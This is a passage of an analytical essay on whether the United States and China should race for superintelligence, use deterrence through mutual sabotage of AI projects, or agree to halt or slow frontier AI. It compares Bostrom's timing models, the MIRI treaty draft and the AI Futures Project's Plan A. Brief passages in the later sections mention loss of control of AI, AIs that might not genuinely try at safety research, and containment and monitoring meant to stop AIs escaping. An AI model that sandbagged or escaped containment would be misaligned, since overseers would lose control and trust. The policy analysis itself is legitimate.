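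People will also disagree about which state is better. American and Chinese officials could each make this calculation sincerely, conclude that their own country should win, and end up in a race that both consider the worst outcome for the world. People in other countries may trust neither government. Palfrey, who supports American leadership in some areas, calls the American record of protecting children and marginalised communities from new technology "uneven at best". A humanitarian case for racing needs evidence that the favoured state would use its control well, including over people who cannot vote in its elections.

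### What governments owe their own citizens

A government may put its own citizens first. It spends taxes on their schools and hospitals, and few people think it should spend most of the money abroad. On this view, a humanitarian standard suits a charity or the United Nations but not a president.

The payoffs show how strongly a government would have to favor its own people for racing to be the better choice. Suppose it gives its own state's payoff full weight and the rival's a weight of w. Racing alone is worth 3.2 + 0.6w, and a mutual pause is worth 2.5 + 2.5w. Racing is better only if w is below about 0.37, so the government would have to count its own people nearly three times as much as the rival's. Including people in other countries would lower the threshold further. Governments often give foreigners less weight than that, but doing so is more extreme than simply putting their own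 citizens first.

Helping citizens first is also morally different from endangering foreigners to do it. Parents may spend their money on their own children, but they may not put a neighbour's child in danger to give theirs an advantage. The best reply is that the race is self-defence. Most accounts of just war allow a country to impose some risk on bystanders in defending itself, if the harm is proportionate to the threat. A small risk to bystanders might pass that test if the alternative were conquest, but a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of killing everyone would be much harder to justify, especially if the country could protect itself by making its nuclear deterrent more secure.

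### The cost of delay

Delaying superintelligence could also harm people. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

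Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the size of the medical gain, and would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

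Safety research may reduce the risk while people wait, so the practical choice is when to launch. In a second model, Bostrom weighs each year's safety progress against the deaths during that year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the annual death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, this threshold is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes a little over nine years to fall that far, and one that starts at 20% takes about eight months.

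This version of the model overstates the harm of waiting. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual rate is about 0.75% of the world's population, or 62 million people a year, because most people are not yet old. With that rate, the formula implies that it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to about 6% instead of 19%. But the death rate of the people now alive would rise as they aged, so the argument for launching would become stronger over time.

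As a rough rule from the same figures, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, even if superintelligence would end all deaths on the day of its launch. In Gan's example, a mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 30 points compared with a mutual race. If that catastrophe meant extinction, the reduction would justify about 40 years of delay. Deaths during a delay are therefore a weak objection to a pause of a year or two that makes real progress on safety, but a serious one to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which foresees a halt lasting decades. A 20-year halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 15 points to save as many lives as it lost.

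Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before they deploy it fully. Researchers would learn fastest during the pause because they could test the system itself. A developer with a rival close behind might have to skip it. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level at that point, both might suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. His argument therefore supports fast development, but not a race so close that nobody can risk pausing at the end.

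A pause could do harm besides delay. Bostrom warns that it could drive development into secret or military programmes, lead governments to build a powerful apparatus of control, or turn into a permanent ban. A humanitarian has to count those harms too, and they depend on how governments design the pause. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out consent, future generations and what people want. Bostrom's models consider only people alive today. Counting future generations would make extinction far worse and would usually justify a longer wait. Häggström also doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, but the models do have a gap here, since life expectancy cannot show which gambles people would choose. In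 an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone defending the paper concedes that the paper's moral perspective may be only part of a more plausible view.

### Whether restraint would preserve inequality

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off strengthens the case for moving quickly, because people who are old, sick or poor have the least time to wait and the least to lose. Unlike a comfortable 30-year-old in California, a sick 70-year-old in Malawi probably cannot wait two decades for safer AI.

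An agreement to pause development might also leave every country except the United States and China permanently behind. Many governments have a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament while the others agreed never to acquire any. Frustration with the slow pace of disarmament helped prompt the humanitarian initiative.

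But a race could make this inequality worse. In Gan's payoffs, a state that races alone and wins takes all the control, while a mutual pause leaves control divided. Palfrey similarly fears that the present course will let a few countries use AI to gain much more authority.

Faster progress in the leading countries doesn't guarantee faster help for the poor, either. Companies developed Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year, but at the end of 2021, a year after the first vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Like Bostrom's patient in urgent need of surgery, people in poor countries benefit from speed only if they have access to the treatment.

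A pause on stronger models would still let doctors and teachers everywhere use existing ones. The complaint about inequality is most convincing against a long halt whose terms only the United States and China can change, because poorer countries would have to wait without any assurance of sharing in what came afterward.

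## The view that mutual threats can hold the race back

A government that fears a rival's AI project could threaten to disable it instead of trying to get ahead or negotiate a pause. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will make such threats anyway and should turn the threats into a stable system of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

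### How the threat would work

Suppose China learned that an American project was close to building superintelligence. If the Americans lost control of the system, it could threaten everyone, including China, and if they kept control, they might be able to dominate China. Either danger would give Chinese leaders a reason to disable the project before it succeeded. American leaders would have the same reason to disable a Chinese project. If both governments understood this, neither could expect to complete a bid for dominance, and starting one would look like a waste of money.

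Each state would have to watch the other for signs of such a bid. The main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, defines this as fully autonomous AI research and development. A state that detected one would start with covert interference. If that failed, it could move to open attacks on the project and eventually to wider hostilities. Escalating in steps would give the other government time to back down.

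Under nuclear deterrence, often called mutual assured destruction, neither side attacks, because the victim could still retaliate and destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival's project succeeds, so the threat does not depend on surviving an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. The damage does deter either way, but anonymous sabotage is a poor way to warn a government that it has crossed a line. They also expect less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, since it would only have to last for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they could verify.

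The main attraction of mutual threats is that a state can start making them without a treaty and without trusting its rival. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI development, and military cyber units already prepare to disrupt it. One government can make a threat even if its rival refuses to negotiate, whereas a pause needs both governments to be willing.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

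Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja also think security at most AI companies is lax enough for well-resourced states to learn what those companies are doing. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal its purpose, since the same chips can serve customers or train a stronger model.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes American analysts could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and set off unnecessary sabotage. They might also miss a real advance that came from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models. Senior officials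 from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

A government that thinks it could lose its independence by failing to notice a rival's breakthrough may prefer to risk launching an unnecessary attack. Arnold warns of a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, and so wants to strike first.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. David Abecassis considers this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to the development of superintelligence. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it needs a credible threat to get the inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening things it can already see, such as ordinary AI services or targets unrelated to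 AI. But governments have reason to resist such blackmail, and any inspections they accepted under it would need very close scrutiny.

### Where to draw the line

A nuclear launch is a single event, whereas AI takes over AI research gradually. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compared this to slicing a salami, because a country can approach superintelligence in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress have arguably begun, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering. It is hard to say when that help would become recursive self-improvement.

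Abecassis adds that a company training a better programming model also moves closer to automated AI research, whether or not it means to. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. It is unclear what an aircraft would have to do before NATO shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it expected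 no response.

Ambiguity about where the line is works less well if staying far from it means giving up a lot. Russia gives up little by leaving the American power grid alone, but an AI company that stayed well away from automated research would give up some of its most valuable work. The company therefore has a strong incentive to keep testing how far it can go.

Mutual threats also depend on rivals having enough time to respond. Abecassis thinks a recursion might move too fast for rivals to identify it and react, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Rivals could see those more easily and would have longer to respond, but the restriction would delay many harmless uses of AI.

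### Whether sabotage would do enough damage

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do much more than slow a project down, since developers could return to an earlier saved version of a model. In tabletop exercises, where people play the governments in a crisis, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other covertly. Both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis acknowledges that these exercises are a limited sample.

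Open attacks could do more damage, but even they might not be enough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay, Mazarr restates an objection he made in 2025 with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so the threat may give it little reason to stop. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, a state gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 3.2 from racing alone. Suppose successful sabotage puts the racing state back at 2.5, minus any further losses from the attempt. Without further losses, racing never leaves the state worse off than pausing, so the threat gives it no reason to pause. If sabotage works half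 the time, the further losses must exceed 0.7 to make pausing the better choice. If it works nine times out of ten, losses of about 0.08 are enough.

Some of those losses would come from wasted investment in data centres. Highly reliable sabotage might therefore be enough to deter a state, especially if its leaders disliked risk. If sabotage were less reliable, deterrence would require a heavier punishment, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry, which would be more likely to start a war.

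Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival insists on racing. The rival would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would leave less for research. If it also refused inspections and negotiations, other states would learn something about its intentions.

### Risking war with a nuclear power

Even a state that could disable a rival's project might not dare to. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders could decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. American leaders might expect this and treat a Chinese threat as a bluff.

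Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether China or the United States would attack the other. Wildeford and Delaney also note that governments regard training AI as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and argue that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

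Delaney later quantified these doubts, assuming the United States leads in AI. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and, if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

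The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Some of those cases might end with American companies rebuilding in better-protected sites, but others could end in war. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and they treat the steps as largely independent, although China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. Even so, they show that a threat strong enough to matter could fail very badly.

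*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might lead a state to attack before a rival gains a lasting advantage. The AI newsletter Import AI concludes from the paper that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Anyone advising governments therefore faces a dilemma, because MAIM depends on leaders believing that superintelligence would be decisive, and the same belief could persuade them to attack.

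A RAND analysis republished in Argentina, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, finds that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against an unclear danger. States other than China and the United States might also act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

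### Whether AI projects should stay exposed

MAIM works only while each side can still damage the other's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to fortify their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

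This advice conflicts with the case for winning the race, which depends on protecting American models from theft. It may also undermine another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because security weak enough to let in a foreign government may also let in others. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States would protect its data centres, conceal its progress, and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They call this policy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without close coordination between the two governments.

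Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace. Neither superpower could disarm the other, so neither gained by attacking first. If AI projects stay vulnerable and governments stand ready to attack them, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", as Mazarr and the two RAND colleagues called it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each protects its own and avoids falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry and defences against new AI-enabled weapons.

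Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They have a point, since a frightened government might attack even if no one had proposed a theory of deterrence. But governments can choose whether to leave projects exposed and announce threats, and Mazarr recommends different choices. The better choice depends partly on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, with no single moment when one state could dominate the rest. If using AI to automate AI research instead turned a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, states would find it hard to keep a promise not to attack.

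The RAND proposals also do less to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Frelinger and Mueller say that their proposal does not try to restrict the pace of progress. By a humanitarian standard, MAIM's advantage is that it might allow more time for safety research, and its disadvantage is the added chance of a nuclear war that would kill people in countries with no part in the dispute.

### A substitute for an agreement or a way to enforce one

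Minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead towards one. States would begin with spying and threats, then accept inspections because the alternative was so dangerous. They argue that a wary government is unlikely to agree to a voluntary halt unless it can detect and stop violations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had proposed the reverse order in *Time* magazine in 2023. Countries would first agree to a moratorium on frontier AI, and would then "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such an agreement would solve some of MAIM's problems. The parties could define violations and let inspectors check for them, so they would be less likely to attack a harmless project by mistake.

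Both countries would also have to limit their own AI development. Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate, but that it would be more willing to slow down if China did too. If both slowed down, they would in effect have an agreement, even if neither had signed anything. Delaney thinks verification would be crucial to making it last for years or decades, because without it each side would feel pressure to stage a breakout first.

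Deterrence is therefore more plausible as a reason to negotiate an agreement, or as a last resort for enforcing one, than as a permanent replacement for one. Attacking a nuclear power would remain dangerous under a treaty, so the parties would also want a milder response to cheating, such as restarting their own development.

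## The view that rivals should agree to limit or halt frontier AI

If rivals rely only on mutual threats, each government has to guess what the other would treat as an attack on its security. An agreement would settle that in advance. Two groups have each drafted a detailed agreement. MIRI's would stop frontier development until superintelligence can be built safely, which could take decades. The one from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would slow development so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. Both groups assume that the United States and China do not trust each other, and neither thinks its plan is close to adoption.

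### A halt

The stricter proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI published in November 2025. Any state could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. The aim is global membership, because a smaller pause would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

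The main limit would bar developers from using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of existing models.

These limits would keep new training runs below the current frontier. Training DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and a new model could use only a quarter as many. People could keep using R1 and other existing models.

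Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full rated speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore break the lower limit in secret but would struggle to break the upper one. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory.

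A limit on compute weakens as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the limit in five years would be as capable as one that needs 243 times as much compute today. So they would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or monitoring harder, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". Larger training runs could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors would interview researchers, of whom perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the relevant skills. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

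If the two governments disagreed about changing a limit, the existing limit would stay in place. The head of the technical body could make an urgent change for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve it. Deadlock would therefore favour whichever government wanted the stricter rule, and a government that came to think the halt was unnecessary could not lift it without its rival's consent.

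States that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. Those that refused would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions and visa bans, and eventually efforts to disrupt their AI projects. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips but whose status China disputes, could take part without becoming a party, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It says it is bound by that treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors.

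Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also admit that leaving the chips in existence would let a violator move quickly. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI. The halt could end once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence.

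### A slowdown

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes year by year what the group thinks governments should do instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

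The Plan A scenario assumes that the United States makes wise decisions and that China behaves as it would in reality. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that China accepts a deal partly because it fears the same dangers and partly because it is losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

The two governments reach their agreement in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. New training stops while each country declares its chips and moves them into data centres that the other can audit. After long negotiations, training resumes under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same pace. Private companies still build and sell the models. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator, but every government can see what the others allow.

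Developers also have to publish how they train their models, which lets outside researchers check for dangers and lets companies in other countries catch up. Customers' conversations stay private. The model weights also stay private, because anyone with a copy could use them in a secret project.

In the scenario, the ceiling on AI capability stops rising around 2035, at the level of top human experts. Companies then put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, inside data centres designed to prevent the AIs from escaping. By 2040, researchers are confident enough to hand some ultimate powers, such as control of nuclear missiles, to AIs they have shown to be trustworthy, while human governments still make everyday policy. Development of superintelligence then restarts, though the pause could continue if alignment remained unsolved.

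Life would change quickly even during the slowdown. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor. The economy would roughly double each year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have jobs, and a public dividend would support everyone.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says that he and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it did, he thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, compared with a better-than-even chance of losing control of AI in the present race. On the rough rule drawn from Bostrom's figures, a ten-year delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 7.5 percentage points. Kokotajlo expects a drop several times larger, but this depends on an estimate of the danger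 that many researchers would dispute.

### Where the two plans part

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Leaders accept the danger, preferably before AI can automate AI research | An alarmed US president acts in 2029 |
| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ operations | A shared ceiling, rising to top human experts by about 2035 |
| Research | Ban on making general AI more capable | Publication, with bans on methods judged dangerous |
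| Duration | Until superintelligence is safe, possibly decades | About 11 years, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |
| Still allowed | Existing models, small training runs, approved specialised AI | Sale and use of better models, up to the ceiling |

The plans differ partly because their proponents disagree about how long a treaty can last. The AI Futures Project takes seriously the idea of a full halt, which it calls Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the group as saying that even a well-implemented halt could plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. The group wants to make as much progress on safety as possible before then. Scher and colleagues answer that five years might not be enough, and that a treaty designed for a long halt can always end early.

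They also disagree about whether AI can do the safety research. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for this "an irresponsible gamble", because the first AIs able to help might be too weak to solve the problem or might not be trying to. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers working alone would probably need more than a decade. If he is right, a halt that excludes expert-level AI would have to last a long time, so MIRI's plan depends even more than Plan A on durable treaties.

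The two plans take opposite approaches to research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that publication would eventually spread an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The project's members replied that Plan A does slow algorithmic progress, and that censorship would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. But publication gives the algorithm to everyone, including people no treaty binds, so it is a reasonable policy only as long as dangerous AI needs large data centres.

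### Undoing the gains if a deal fails

Plan A limits what companies do with their chips but lets the number of chips grow, which would make any later race faster. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would therefore take two weeks in 2033 (5², or 25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (5⁴, or about 600 times faster).

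In the scenario, the United States and China back their deal with "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize or destroy them. Chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending encrypted permission. If the deal collapses, both countries lose the computing power they have added since it began.

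Davidson doubts that a government would go through with this. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, since the cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly, and by then they would make up most of the economy. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks, but here it could discourage a government from punishing a cheat.

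China would have another reason to hesitate. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%. Each also keeps a protected reserve equal to what it had before the deal, with China holding 8% of the reserved compute and the United States 80%. Destroying all compute outside the reserves would take China from about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

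The scenario's other estimates suggest that much depends on this mechanism. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the project's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If half of those failures led to a loss of control, as Kokotajlo would expect of an ordinary race, they alone would create a 24% chance of catastrophe, well above Kokotajlo's 15% for the whole plan. The 15% figure makes sense only if most failures would be mild or the destruction would usually work.

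Davidson leans towards the reverse arrangement, in which governments freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but nobody would want to scrap thousands of valuable data centres. The drawback is that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts that expanding data centres is a good idea only if rapid growth brings large benefits and verification and the destruction mechanism are reliable.

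### How an agreement could end

A government is more likely to sign if it knows how the limits would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None set conditions for ending the treaty once it had succeeded. Most of their exit terms concern states that want to leave early.

The most important conditions for lifting limits on AI are hard to check. A fixed term of five years would be easy to verify, but AI might not be safe when it ends, and companies could spend those years preparing for the limit to expire. Several years without AI accidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an accident. A council of experts could judge the danger more directly, but governments might not want to leave the decision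 to it.

Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

If the two governments deadlock, Finke's terms favour the one that wants to resume development, while MIRI's favour the one that wants to keep the halt. Finke's terms are easier to sign because neither country would be giving its rival a permanent veto over its AI industry, but they also give the government more eager to resume a reason to stall.

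Finke would also let a state leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke bases the period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, so that members would have time to respond if a state outside the agreement started building one. The notice period offers less protection if the United States or China withdraws, because either would already have the chips and could start a forbidden training run as soon as the period ended. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

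### Why the option could expire

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that if governments wait until the danger is clearer, a limit might be impossible to enforce. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, identifies 15 developments that could remove the option of a limit and asks which of them a government could reverse. A government could change its mind about admitting inspectors, or curb the political influence of AI companies. Recovering chips after they had spread around the world would be much harder, and a government could not erase researchers' knowledge of a better algorithm.

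Developing a model that can automate AI research would be especially hard to undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the best open models are only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no developer knows how to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Once such a model existed, an agreement would have to cover what people did with small clusters of chips as well as what companies trained on large ones.

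Plan A would deliberately create this kind of model. It estimates that without a pause, AI at the level of top experts would be only two months from superintelligence. The plan would keep the weights in heavily guarded data centres and have other AIs watch for suspicious behaviour. These safeguards would have to prevent both theft by governments and escape by the AIs for about five years.

The MIRI draft avoids the problem only if governments adopt it in time. It leaves existing models largely unrestricted on the assumption that they are not dangerous enough to matter. Rendall and colleagues think self-reinforcing AI progress has arguably begun. If a company has a model that can do most AI research work, even an unreleased one, the draft's limits on training would be too weak without new controls on use.

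It is also uncertain how long compute limits would remain useful. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. A 243-fold improvement would take five years at the lower rate and about 16 months at the higher one.

The measures Barnett proposes for now would not slow AI. Governments would limit the spread of chip-making equipment, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and require new chips to report their location and developers to report what their models can do. These measures are much easier to argue for than a halt, since a government can support them without having decided whether it would ever halt AI development. Even Anthropic wants to keep the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

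### Whether both governments would sign and stay

Inspections can show that a rival is complying, but Friedman argues that they give neither government a reason to keep accepting the agreement as leaders, technology and the balance of power change. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Those concessions might persuade Beijing to sign, and they are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment.

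In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay by another critic, a Plan A author answered a similar objection by arguing that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, its interest would fall but American interest would rise. This is plausible, but it means, as Friedman argues, that each country's interest would keep changing during the agreement.

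Kokotajlo's better answer is that breaking the agreement would endanger the country that broke it. A government might lose control of a superintelligence, or a president might use one to end American democracy, whereas a government can control its nuclear weapons and cannot easily use them to win a domestic power struggle. A country that believed this would have a reason to hold back even while it was ahead. But several presidents in a row and China's leaders would all have to believe it.

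Friedman thinks Plan A too readily assumes that Chinese leaders will come to share its view. Those leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to an international system that exposes their research and military projects. This suggests that inspections would cause more trouble than the limit itself, since a government content with weaker AI gives up less by accepting a limit.

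American institutions could also make an agreement harder to reach. Private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would slow Chinese companies too, because they build so heavily on American work. Scher and colleagues would also start small, with transparency and confidence-building measures, and add restrictions as political support grew.

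Friedman favours hotlines, shared tests for dangerous capabilities, inspections of declared civilian data centres, and some relief from export controls in return for cooperation. The two sides agree on much of this, and differ more over whether there is time to build up slowly.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a more specific complaint, that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a joint ban. The critic doubts that either country would leave its economy open to destruction by the other without knowing how they would resolve such disputes. A Plan A author replied that the group had debated adding more structure,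 would welcome a better proposal, and still considered this one an improvement on the present.

MIRI's mutual veto is at least a clear rule, and it suits an agreement meant to keep a limit in place. It would work badly in Plan A, where the limit is supposed to rise, because the country that was behind could refuse every increase until it had caught up.

Other countries would have little say in either plan. Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient sites for vulnerable data centres, and that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would demand something for their cooperation. Astral Codex Ten describes countries outside the central bargain as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. By a humanitarian standard, that is much better than a race that endangers them and offers them nothing,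 though their share would depend on two governments they cannot vote out.

### Surveillance and state power

A government with the power to enforce these limits could use that power against its own citizens. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A would give governments physical access to most of the computers that run AI, when businesses, politicians and ordinary people would rely on AI for almost everything. The plan includes a promise not to store some customers' data, but at the plan's caps, the systems covered by even a partial version of that promise would have only about 0.1% of the computing power. The critique also finds no mechanism to stop a government from dropping the promise.

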